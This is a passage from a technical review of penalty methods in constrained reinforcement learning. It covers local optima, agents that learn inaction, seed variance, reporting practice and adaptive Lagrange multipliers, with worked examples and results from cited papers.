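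Consider either turn on its own. If the robot also makes the other turn, which happens with probability q, this one raises the return from −M to 10. Otherwise it lowers the return from 1 to −M. The gradient therefore favours turning only if q(M + 10) exceeds (1 − q)(M + 1), which means

q > (M + 1) / (2M + 11)

| Penalty size M | Starting q needed to reach the better policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
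| 1 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |

Making both turns is the best policy for every M in the table, but a larger penalty widens the range of starting points from which gradient ascent ends on the main road. The main-road policy earns 1 point instead of 10. It never violates the constraint, so checking the violation rate would not reveal the problem.

When M = 100, an untrained robot with q = 0.5 starts barely above the threshold. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, two episodes in a row without a turn lower q to about 0.475, and from there the expected gradient leads to the worse policy.

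State augmentation helps here too, by turning the local optimum into a plateau, though a very long one. If the state at the second junction records whether the robot made the first turn, the probability of completing a detour has its own logit, and the gradient always raises it. But the robot can only practise completing a detour after it has made the first turn, and the early penalties make that turn rare. With M = 100, exact gradients and every probability starting at 0.1, the chance of making the first turn falls to a few in a million before the robot completes detours reliably enough (about 92% of the time) for the first turn to increase the expected return. The chance then starts to rise.

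### A plateau: one bad episode

In the ten-step example, with M = 100, a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, the first violating episode cuts p, the probability of choosing "right", from 0.5 to about 0.009 at each step where the agent chose "right" without causing the violation.

The expected gradient at such a step is almost 30 times smaller than before, but it still points towards "right", so this is a plateau. With exact gradients, p takes about 1,200 updates to get back to 0.5, whereas going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 130. With sampled episodes, the agent goes right at such a step about once in 110 episodes, so it rarely earns the point available there.

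The steps harmed by the update depend on the random choices in that one episode. The run loses little reward if the agent went right at two of the nine steps that did not cause the violation, but loses most of its reward for a long time if the agent went right at seven. Both runs look safe, because the same update cut the probability of "right" at step 3 to 0.009. Subtracting the mean return as a baseline halves the change in each logit, which leaves p at about 0.08 and shortens the recovery to about 160 updates.

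A penalty can also make the probability of a mediocre safe action grow faster than that of the best action. Mei and colleagues show this effect without penalties in a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the policy first moves towards the second action and takes over 7,000 exact gradient updates to leave it. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to the best one after 100 updates.

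Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why. As long as the worst action has some probability, it pulls down the average reward, which makes the second action look better than average. Once the policy mostly picks the second action, the best action's logit grows faster only if

π₁ / π₃ ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

Here π₁ and π₃ are the probabilities of the best and worst actions, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three rewards. In the example, the best action has to be at least 4 times as likely as the worst. If the worst action instead violates a constraint and earns −100, the best action has to be about 505 times as likely.

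The delay can be far longer when there are many states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of states in which the logit of the best action in a later state keeps falling until the policy has improved in earlier states.

### Agents that learn to do nothing

Inaction is a common local optimum, because an agent that does nothing rarely violates a constraint. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gave an early demonstration, using PPO agents in a gridworld based on Conway's Game of Life. The agents earned points for creating patterns of live cells in marked places or removing unwanted ones, and received a penalty for every other cell that differed from its starting state. The next table shows the results on levels where nothing changed unless the agent disturbed it. Scores and side effects are fractions of the largest possible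 value.

| Penalty per changed cell | Score, creating | Side effects, creating | Score, removing | Side effects, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Wainwright and Eckersley considered a penalty of 1 a good trade-off and found that agents with larger penalties tended towards inaction. On the creation task, the average episode ran close to the 1,000-step limit when the penalty was 1.5 or 2.

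On levels where some cells changed at random, a penalty of 1.5 reduced the scores to 0.03 and 0.01. These results are weaker evidence that the agent got stuck, because it was also penalised for changes it hadn't caused. On a third task, reaching an exit, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 7% without reducing side effects. Only one agent was trained per setting, so small differences mean little.

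*IMAGINE* (Leite, Conceição and Grilo, 2026) reports the same behaviour in simulated drones meant to explore a building. With a collision penalty in early versions of the reward, the drones stayed still. They started moving when the reward counted only newly discovered area instead of the total area discovered so far, because a stationary drone then earned nothing. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) deliberately set the collision penalty too high for a robot arm that had to press a button, and an existing method then produced policies that never touched the button.

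Language models can learn to decline questions in much the same way. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less with all three random seeds. When forced to answer them, the model was still right at least 94% of the time.

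The parameters that control declining are shared across all questions, so penalties on the hard ones also discouraged the model from answering the easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. They also prove that the collapse doesn't occur if every question has its own parameter.

This was a temporary plateau, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model. With the one seed tested, its median probability of answering stayed near 1 in 10,000 for about 6,000 updates and then recovered. The smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 updates. The average reward can hide such a collapse, because it rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

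Training can also get stuck at a policy that violates the constraint. In preliminary experiments for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a collision ended the episode, and a robot arm trained without the paper's safety term learned to collide in every episode. This may not have been a local optimum, because the reward function subtracts the distance to the goal and a fixed amount at every step, so colliding early could have raised the return. Comparing the stuck policy's penalised return with that of a known feasible policy would settle the question.

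### Zero collapse: runs that improve and then fail

A run can also learn well at first and later lose its gains. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in five auctions per episode against a rival who always bid 5. The highest bidder won and paid its own bid at once. Each win was worth 10 points at the end of the episode, so the best bid was just above 5 and the maximum return was 25. An agent that bid below 5 lost the auction and paid nothing.

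An agent earns more as it lowers its bids, until it crosses the threshold and its reward drops to zero. If it loses every auction, every return is zero, and REINFORCE without a baseline makes no update. Episodes with some wins can push the policy below the threshold, but once it is there, few episodes have the wins that could bring it back.

Each setting used three random seeds, and the agents started with bids around 10. In the basic set-up, no REINFORCE run sustained a high reward, with or without a baseline. All runs improved briefly and then collapsed at the smallest of three step sizes, and none earned a meaningful reward at the largest. The clearest example of late failure was an actor-critic method at its middle step size, where all three seeds improved substantially, then dropped to almost zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

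To find out why, Kumar and colleagues examined the critic in a repeat of one of these runs, shortly before the point where the original had collapsed. With two auctions left, a losing bid was worth about 10 points and a bid just above 5 was worth about 15, but the critic valued them at about 0 and −5. It had learned the immediate cost of winning but not the payment at the end, so it ranked the two bids in the wrong order and pushed the policy towards losing. This was one checkpoint from one run, so it doesn't show that every collapse had the same cause.

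They then tried limiting how far each update could move the parameters. They also tried replacing the network's output function, ReLU, which is zero for all negative inputs, with a smooth one. The table shows the number of runs whose average reward over the last 100 rounds of training was at least 5.

| Change | REINFORCE | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
| Limited updates | 18 of 18 | 6 of 9 |
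| Smooth output | 15 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
| Both | 17 of 18 | 4 of 9 |

The rows differ in step size and training length, so they can't be used to rank the changes precisely. But either change fixed most REINFORCE runs, and neither was reliable with a critic. Taking smaller steps doesn't correct an update that points in the wrong direction. The smooth output's success also suggests that the problem came partly from the network, not just from the auction's threshold. A baseline made REINFORCE steadier in some settings but didn't prevent collapse in the basic set-up.

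The flat region in this experiment gives zero reward and no penalty. In a task with a penalty of M, violating episodes have large negative returns, so REINFORCE without a baseline keeps updating the policy there. The flat region is more like a safe agent that does nothing and receives zero reward, because its episodes contain no information about how to do better. The critic's error also applies to penalised training, since a critic that misjudges a delayed penalty can rank a violating action above a safe one. The pattern of improving and then collapsing applies too, which is a good reason to save copies of the policy during training and not just at the end.

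Chance can lead an agent into inaction even without a neural network. In *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) gave 100 Q-learning agents a choice between an action with a noisy reward averaging 1 and an action whose reward was always 0. All the agents started with correct estimates, but each eventually had a run of low rewards and switched to the zero-reward action. None switched back permanently, because the constant reward gave them no reason to.

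### When a penalty method does find the best policy

Penalised training can avoid getting stuck at local optima in some problems. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* proves that a policy-gradient penalty method can get as close as desired to the best policy when the agent tries to visit states and actions as evenly as possible under a constraint. The method adds a quadratic penalty for exceeding the constraint's limit. The resulting objective can be a complicated function of the policy's parameters, but it has no inferior local optima when expressed in terms of how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The proof carries this property over to the parameters.

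The proof relies on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the policy is a softmax whose logits vary smoothly with the parameters.
- A small change in the visit frequencies never requires a very large change in the parameters. The paper verifies this for policies with a separate, bounded logit for each state and action, when episodes can start in any state.
- The constraint is a smooth, convex function of the visit frequencies. An expected cost qualifies.
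- Strong duality holds, meaning that the best choice of Lagrange multiplier gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem. Only the guarantee about the constraint itself needs this.

Under these assumptions, the final policy's expected shortfall and expected violation are both at most ε. The penalty weight has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, and the number of episodes grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many episodes. The guarantee covers expected cost and allows a small violation, so it does not ensure that a hard constraint is satisfied.

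The detour example is consistent with the theorem. If the state doesn't record the first turn, the penalty depends on a combination of two actions, and the visit frequencies at each junction don't determine how often that combination occurs. Recording the first turn fixes this, but the robot then reaches the state after that turn so rarely that a tiny change in its visit frequency can mean a large change in what the robot does there. Starting some episodes in that state would keep the robot practising the second turn.

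In the paper's gridworld experiments, training converged after about 2,200 rounds with a penalty weight of 0.005 and about 10,000 rounds with a weight of 100. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the constraint, raising it further hardly changed the final policy's performance, so in that setting an oversized penalty slowed training but did not trap the agent at a local optimum.

### Preventing and escaping a stuck run

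Starting from a feasible policy helps only if that policy also does the task. In the detour example, never turning is feasible, but it is also the local optimum. Braun and colleagues first searched over complete movements of the robot arm to find ones that pressed the button, then took half of each training batch from the best of them. All the resulting policies still pressed the button despite the raised collision penalty. In a separate comparison, mixing in these examples throughout training worked better than imitating them once at the start. This remedy is harder to apply to PPO and REINFORCE because they can't reuse old episodes as directly.

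If no such policy is available, the untrained policy should at least give every action a reasonable chance. For a single choice among K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues prove that starting with equal probabilities keeps the gap to the best reward below 5K²/t after t updates with the exact gradient. In the auction experiments, 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs with a standard random initialisation received no reward throughout training. Starting with winning bids fixed this but didn't prevent later collapses.

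Raising M gradually can avoid a local optimum that a large penalty would create. In the detour example, the gradient favours turning while M is below (11q − 1)/(1 − 2q). This limit is 2 when q = 0.2 and 17 when q = 0.4, and it disappears once q reaches 0.5. A robot that starts at q = 0.2 with no penalty can therefore learn the detour first, after which M can be raised to any value.

Experimental support for raising penalties gradually is mixed. SafeLife's penalties rose slowly during training, but the larger ones still led to inaction. *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) reports more robust behaviour from a PPO agent that learned when to empty containers under a reward that became stricter in three phases. The last phase also limited how far the policy could move from what it had already learned, so the gain may not come from the gradual tightening alone.

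Starting with too small a penalty is also risky. In the ten-step example with M = 0, the agent learns to go right at step 3. Once it almost always does so, many batches contain only violations, and in those batches a mean baseline cancels any penalty added later. Starting at M = 2, which is above the threshold in this example, avoids the problem. On real equipment, the violations that occur while M is small may also be unacceptable.

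Limiting the size of updates prevents the plateau in the ten-step example. If no logit can move by more than 0.5 per update, the first violating episode lowers the probability of a "right" that didn't cause the violation only to 0.38, where its gradient is almost as large as before. Limiting updates also gives the best results in the auction experiments. But it doesn't remove local optima, and it weakens the penalty when violations are rare, much as GRPO's normalisation does, because a batch containing a violation can't move the policy any further than an ordinary batch.

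Mei and Osband change the update more selectively, giving less weight to actions that are both unlikely and worse than average, so that these actions no longer make a mediocre alternative look good. Their method left the bad starting point in the three-action example much faster than the ordinary gradient. They prove that it converges to the best policy when each state has its own parameters, but give a counterexample with shared parameters. In an image-classification test with a neural network, it still recovered from bad starts faster. The method needs care with a hard constraint because it gives less weight to rare violations.

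Keeping the policy random enough to continue trying alternatives works best before the policy collapses. Che and colleagues show that the gradient of an entropy bonus vanishes as an action's probability approaches zero, as does the gradient of the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. Both therefore do the least to restore an action when the policy has almost stopped taking it.

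A log barrier, which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses as a way to ensure exploration, doesn't have this weakness. It adds to the objective a small multiple of the average log-probability of all actions, which falls without limit as any action becomes impossible. In the ten-step example, a barrier of weight 0.1 raises the probability of a harmless "right" action at p = 0.009 with a gradient of about 0.05, compared with 0.009 from the task reward and 0.004 from an entropy bonus of the same weight. But the barrier also keeps the forbidden action possible. With M = 100, p₃ stops falling at about 1 in 2,000, so a designer has to reduce the barrier's weight towards the end of training.

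## Testing a result across random seeds

Two runs with the same code, task and penalty can end with very different policies. In the ten-step example with M = 100, the random choices in the first violating episode can determine whether a run keeps most of its reward or loses it for a long time.

A designer therefore needs many test episodes to check whether the trained policy respects the constraint, and many training runs to check whether training again would produce another policy that does.

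### What a seed changes

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In policy-gradient training, it fixes the network's initial weights, the actions the policy samples, and the random events in a simulated environment, such as gusts of wind. In PPO, it also fixes the order in which the algorithm processes each batch. Small early differences between runs can grow because the agent's actions determine what it experiences next.

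Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't guarantee an identical result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the seed separately for Python and two numerical libraries, and warns that runs on GPUs may still differ in detail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that fixing the seed also doesn't show whether the method would work with another one.

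Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether unlucky initial weights explain failed runs, using an actor-critic agent that controlled simulated bodies from camera images. They ran 40 seeds on each of five tasks, chosen for their high variance. On a walking task, several runs had learned nothing after 500 of the 1,000 episodes, and most of those never recovered. The remaining runs varied fairly little.

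They then started pairs of runs from the same weights and the same early experience, and let everything else vary. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, which counts against the idea that some starting weights are good and others bad. In the failed runs, the network's outputs had grown so large that the function limiting each action to between −1 and 1 was almost flat, which left hardly any gradient to learn from. A large penalty creates a similar plateau in the ten-step example.

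All the runs seemed to start in this condition, and most escaped it. A combination of fixes, mainly rescaling the features in the network's last hidden layer, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third of its original value. The agent was trained without a penalty, but the result suggests that a wide spread between seeds can be a fault worth fixing.

Different seeds sometimes give similar results. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on answers from an older version of itself. At every learning rate that led to a collapse, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch. But a designer can't know in advance whether the seeds will agree, and seeds that agree may all have failed.

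### Why averages mislead

Penalised runs often split into distinct groups. Some learn a good feasible policy, some get stuck doing nothing, and some never stop violating the constraint. The invented results below are for the drone that can earn up to 200 points. Its existing controller earns 150 and never leaves the corridor.

| Seed | Task return | Violations in 1,000 test episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
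| 1 | 184 | 0 | Feasible and good |
| 2 | 181 | 0 | Feasible and good |
| 3 | 186 | 0 | Feasible and good |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | Feasible and idle |
| 5 | 197 | 310 | Still violating |

Three of the five drones clearly beat the controller without a single violation. But judged by its mean return of 152 and mean violation rate of 6.2%, the method appears unsafe and barely a match for the controller. The averages would be the same if every drone earned 152 points and left the corridor in 6.2% of episodes, in which case none would be usable.

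In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025), one of five runs on a simulated running task scored −398.9, while the other four scored between 2,146 and 2,197. The failed run raises the standard deviation from 23 to 1,146 and lowers the mean to about 1,650, far from any of the five scores. The paper includes the failed run in its averages and does not retune the method afterwards, because that would have meant choosing a setting by its test results.

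With few seeds, the average depends heavily on how many runs happen to fail. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a task on which a run either succeeds with a score of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. Eight of ten seeds succeeded, for an average of −144.9. An earlier test of the same program used three seeds, two of which failed, and averaged −178.6. If one run in five fails, at least two of three seeds will fail about 10% of the time.

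*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) handles a similar split by reporting the average over all eight runs, the average over those that escaped an early stall, and the number that escaped, which was six. The second average would be misleading without that number.

Results can still split across seeds when the penalty is adjusted during training. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), the Lagrange multiplier settled at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in three of five seeds on a hard driving task. The paper attributes the split to unlucky early values of the multiplier and too little time for it to recover.

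### How many episodes and how many seeds

If a policy violates the constraint with probability q in each episode, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 test episodes, the bound is about 0.3% with no violations, 0.47% with one, and 0.63% with two.

The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble those the agent will face in use. If the policy always takes its most likely action and the environment has no randomness, then 1,000 episodes from the same starting point are identical and provide no more information than one.

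The bound also applies only to the policy tested. Suppose that 30% of training runs produce a policy that violates the constraint in every episode, and the rest produce one that never does. Testing one policy for 1,000 episodes then gives either no violations or 1,000. We can tell from the first episode which kind of policy it is, and the other 999 give no further information about what the next run will produce.

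To learn how often future runs will fail, the designer has to count runs. The same formula applies, with n as the number of seeds and q as the share of runs that fail.

| Seeds tested, all successful | Chance of this result if 30% of runs fail | 95% upper bound on the share of runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 29 | less than 0.01% | 10% |
| 59 | less than 0.01% | 5% |

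Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a method that fails nearly half the time. Pooling episodes across runs can hide this uncertainty. Ten runs with 1,000 clean episodes each make 10,000 clean episodes, for which the formula gives a bound of 0.03% on the average violation rate of those ten policies. The chance that an eleventh run fails could still be as high as 26%.

Testing across seeds matters most when a new policy will be trained for every building or after every software change, because the user then needs to know how often training fails. Someone who will deploy one trained policy and never retrain it can rely mainly on a long test of that policy. A short test is enough to detect a run that violates the constraint in half its episodes, so it makes sense to test many seeds briefly and save the long test for the policy that will be deployed.

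Comparisons between penalty sizes need many seeds too. Suppose all five runs succeed with M = 100 but only three of five succeed with M = 10. If two of the ten runs were going to fail whatever the penalty, there would be a 22% chance that both were in the M = 10 group.

### When the seed matters more than the method

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gave an influential early demonstration of how far apart two five-seed averages of the same method can be. Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The p-value shouldn't be taken literally, because these statistics are averages along the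 whole curve and ten runs allow 126 such splits, some more striking than others.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper. Many of the more recent penalty experiments described so far also used one to five seeds.

Henderson and colleagues found other hidden differences. Three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the running task. In another algorithm, multiplying every reward by a constant sometimes changed the results greatly, and not in a consistent direction. This could also affect comparisons between penalties, because changing M changes the scale of the returns.

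*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (Yuan, 2026) shows the effect of seeds in penalised training. It uses PPO to train an agent to choose doses in simulated cancer-drug trials. After each group of patients, normally three, the agent raises, keeps or lowers the dose. It gains 1 point if it ends the episode with the right dose or correctly finds that no dose is safe, and loses 1 point otherwise. It also loses 0.05 points for each serious toxic reaction. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds, with each policy tested on 5,000 simulated trials.

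| Measure | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decision | 56.1% ± 1.7 | 59.5% ± 0.3 |
| Serious toxic reactions per trial | 6.5 ± 0.6 | 9.8 ± 1.2 |
| Patients given an unsafe dose | 17.7% ± 2.7 | 35.8% ± 6.9 |
| Trials wrongly stopped early | 3.5% ± 2.0 | 0.4% ± 0.3 |

With the penalty, the share of correct decisions ranged from 53.8% to 58.1% across seeds. The standard error from testing one policy on 5,000 trials is only about 0.7 percentage points, so most of that range comes from real differences between the policies. Testing each policy on more trials would have made its estimate more precise without narrowing the range.

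Five seeds were still enough to show that the penalty reduces toxicity, because the drop of about 3.3 reactions per trial is large compared with the spread between seeds. They couldn't establish which of two learning rates was better, as the averages were 56.1% and 56.8% correct decisions. The last row shows this task's version of idleness, since an agent that stops a trial avoids any further toxicity penalties. That figure varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation more than half the mean. Because the penalty here sets a trade-off rather than a hard constraint, these results don't show how often a run would fail a zero-violation test.

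A language-model experiment shows that an effect can even change sign between seeds. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. They measured how much its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning by comparing decisions made after the first half of the reasoning with decisions made after neutral filler text. A positive gap means that the reasoning's content kept the model closer to its original decisions than the filler did.

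| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions, plus a bonus for relying on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

All six gaps are statistically significant if each test item counts as a separate observation. Yet someone who trained one model per reward could have found either reward better, depending on the seed. The bonus leads by 0.180 in the second pair of runs, but the plain reward leads by 0.047 in the third. Across all runs, the bonus leads by an average of 0.056, about one standard error. Mendi and Bent conclude that a comparison of rewards should count training runs, not test items, as observations.

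The same rule applies to violation rates. On a simulated driving task, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared PPO with a multiplier against a version that also used signals from a vision-language model. Each method had six runs of 200 test episodes, from three seeds at two training lengths. The rate of catastrophic episodes was 13.2% without the vision-language signals and 12.7% with them. The seed-based confidence interval for the change runs from a reduction of 3.1 percentage points to an increase of 1.9, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is safer.

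### Reporting only the best run

Some papers present the best of several seeds. *SPIRE* (Zhou, Garg and colleagues, 2024) combines planning, imitation and reinforcement learning to teach a simulated robot arm. Its main results give the best of five seeds on each task, judged on 50 attempts, and an appendix describes the rest. On three of the tasks, some seeds did far worse than the others.

| Task | SPIRE, best seed | SPIRE, mean | SPIRE, worst seed | Imitation alone, mean |
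|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load a coffee machine | 100% | 88.0% | 40% | 96.8% |
| Assemble three pieces | 100% | 84.0% | 22% | 63.6% |
| Build a frame and hang a tool on it | 94% | 54.0% | 0% | 9.2% |

On the tool-hanging task, two seeds scored 0% and 6%, while the other three scored at least 82%. On the coffee task, SPIRE's mean is lower than that of imitation alone, even though its best run was perfect. These scores measure task completion, not constraint violations, but reporting only the best seed would hide violations too.

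Zhou and colleagues explain that in failed runs the policy can suddenly move away from the behaviour it had imitated. They considered five seeds too few to measure how often this happens, so they compared only the runs in which it didn't happen. Having too few seeds is a good reason to run more, but not to leave the failures out of the main comparison, because someone who trains the robot once needs to know that two of the five runs achieved almost nothing.

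Training five policies and keeping the best is sensible if the report says so and counts the resources used for all five. The chosen policy then needs a new test, because the test used to select it tends to overstate its performance. Suppose five drones each leave their corridor in 1% of episodes, and the designer tests each one 50 times. The probability that at least one shows no violations is 99%. Even if the true rate is 5%, the probability is 33%.

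*RLDISCOVER* retested the winners of its search for this reason, and their scores fell on seven of nine tasks. Agarwal and colleagues found a larger distortion in published comparisons on Atari games. The published results for an algorithm called CURL used the highest score reached rather than the final one, which made CURL appear to beat an older algorithm called DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far higher than CURL's published one.

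Searching over penalty sizes creates the same bias. If a run succeeds 30% of the time whatever the penalty, a designer who tries six values of M with one seed each will see at least one success 88% of the time, and may credit the success to the value of M used in that run. Running the chosen M on new seeds would expose the mistake.

Even when a gain is real, the amount of tuning behind it matters. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, compared versions of PPO with 200 runs per setting. The versions that scored higher after tuning also depended more on tuning for each environment. A penalty that works after a long hyperparameter search may therefore need another search for a new task.

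### Why an interquartile mean hides violations

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs to see how much results varied by chance. The median score across games, then the usual summary, took 50 to 100 runs to estimate reliably. They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom 25% of runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs, and a few extreme scores barely affect it.

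The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results, which makes it a good measure of typical performance but a poor way to tell whether a method breaks a constraint. If 5 of 20 seeds violate the constraint in every episode and the other 15 never do, the interquartile mean of the violation rate is zero. The median is worse, because it would stay at zero even if nine seeds failed.

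The performance profile, another of their recommendations, suits the question better. It gives the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. Applied to violation rates, it shows the share of runs that violate the constraint in more than 1 episode per 1,000, which is 25% in the example with 20 seeds.

An interquartile mean is harmless if the worst results are reported with it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trained each method with ten seeds, used ten episodes to choose one saved policy from each run, and then evaluated that policy on 1,000 episodes. It reports interquartile means along with the largest violation in any episode and the lowest share of safe episodes for any seed. The longer evaluation was necessary because a policy that violates the constraint in 5% of episodes would complete ten episodes without a violation about 60% of the time.

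### What to report

- **Every seed's return and violation rate.** Give the task return without the penalty, the number of test episodes, and whether the policy sampled its actions or always took the most likely one. List runs that crashed or that someone stopped early.
- **The worst seed.** Give its violation rate and its largest violation, and say whether it was idle or unsafe. Watch recordings of its behaviour too. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer whose learning curve suggested success, although it had only learned to curl up and flail.
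- **The selection rule.** State how many runs and saved policies were candidates, which test decided between them, and how the winner did on new episodes. Fix the rule before looking at the results.
- **The penalty sizes tried.** Include the values that failed and the number of seeds for each, then run the chosen value on seeds that played no part in the search.

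## When to replace the fixed penalty

With a fixed penalty, the designer must choose M, and the algorithm must attribute each penalty to the actions that caused it. Most alternatives address only the choice of M. They adjust the penalty automatically or replace M with another setting, but the policy still learns from a penalised reward. Methods that block a forbidden action before the agent takes it can avoid both problems, if someone can supply a rule or model that recognises the action.

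### Multipliers that adjust during training

A Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that the algorithm updates after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost in the batch, d is the limit and η is a step size. The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Between updates to λ, the policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost.

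Suppose that in the ten-step example each violation counts as 1, the limit is 0, λ starts at 0 and both step sizes are 0.1. With exact gradients, the policy at first moves towards "right" at step 3, because λ is still below 1, the smallest penalty that works here. λ passes 1 after about 19 updates, and p₃ starts to fall. After 10,000 updates, λ is about 5.4 and p₃ is about 1 in 4,000. This method avoids having to choose M, but a fixed penalty of 100 would have reduced p₃ to about 1 in 100,000 in the same number of updates.

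A limit of zero also means that the multiplier λ can rise but never fall, because the cost can't be negative. A slow or unlucky start therefore leaves λ high for the rest of training. Much of the theory doesn't cover this case. *CSPO*, for example, assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. If a policy with no violations exists, setting d to a small positive number such as 0.001 fixes both problems, but it also permits violations at that rate.

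*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adapted multipliers to actor-critic training. Some constraints, such as a limit on a robot's average torque over an episode, don't have the step-by-step structure required to train a critic. The paper's algorithm, RCPO, therefore trains the policy and critic on a substitute per-step reward, r − λc, with the usual discounting. It updates λ from the original constraint, measured over whole episodes. The critic learns fastest and λ changes slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ.

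*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* proves that its algorithm, RCPO, converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original constraint. The paper's example of such a minimum is a robot that applies no torque, so the guarantee does not rule out an idle robot.

In their experiments, six simulated robots had to keep average torque below 25%. The next table gives torque and reward for four of them.

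| Robot | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Humanoid | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Walker | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |

A weight of 0.1 was too small for the swimmer and stopped the HalfCheetah from earning any reward. RCPO came close to the limit on all four robots but slightly exceeded it on two. Its worst result was on Walker, where an agent with no penalty used 24.6% torque and earned 3,364. The comparison favors RCPO because Tessler and colleagues tried only two other fixed weights, 0 and 0.00001, and a finer search might have found a good one for each robot.

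### Why multipliers oscillate

The ordinary update adds up all past excesses, so the multiplier λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost falls to the limit. The cost then drops well below the limit, λ slowly comes down, and the cycle repeats.

Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a remedy borrowed from control engineering. PID control sets the multiplier from three terms:

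λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · Σe + K_D · Δ)

The current excess is e = C − d, Σe is the sum of past excesses, and Δ is the latest rise in cost. With K_I alone, this is the ordinary multiplier. The K_P term responds immediately to an excess and vanishes as soon as the excess does, which damps the oscillation. The K_D term can respond to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. In Achiam's experiments, these changes made training much more stable, but the designer must set three gains instead of one penalty M.

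None of this improves credit assignment. At any given moment λ is a penalty size, so the earlier results for M apply to it. If λ is 20 while p₃ is still 0.5, a step that plays no part in the violation needs about 370 episodes with a mean baseline, just as it would with M = 20. A critic whose only input is the step number still assigns a late penalty to step 10. A multiplier can reduce the noise if it settles at a lower value than the designer would have chosen. RCPO also benefits from applying the penalty as costs occur, but a fixed penalty can be applied that way too.

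### Several requirements at once

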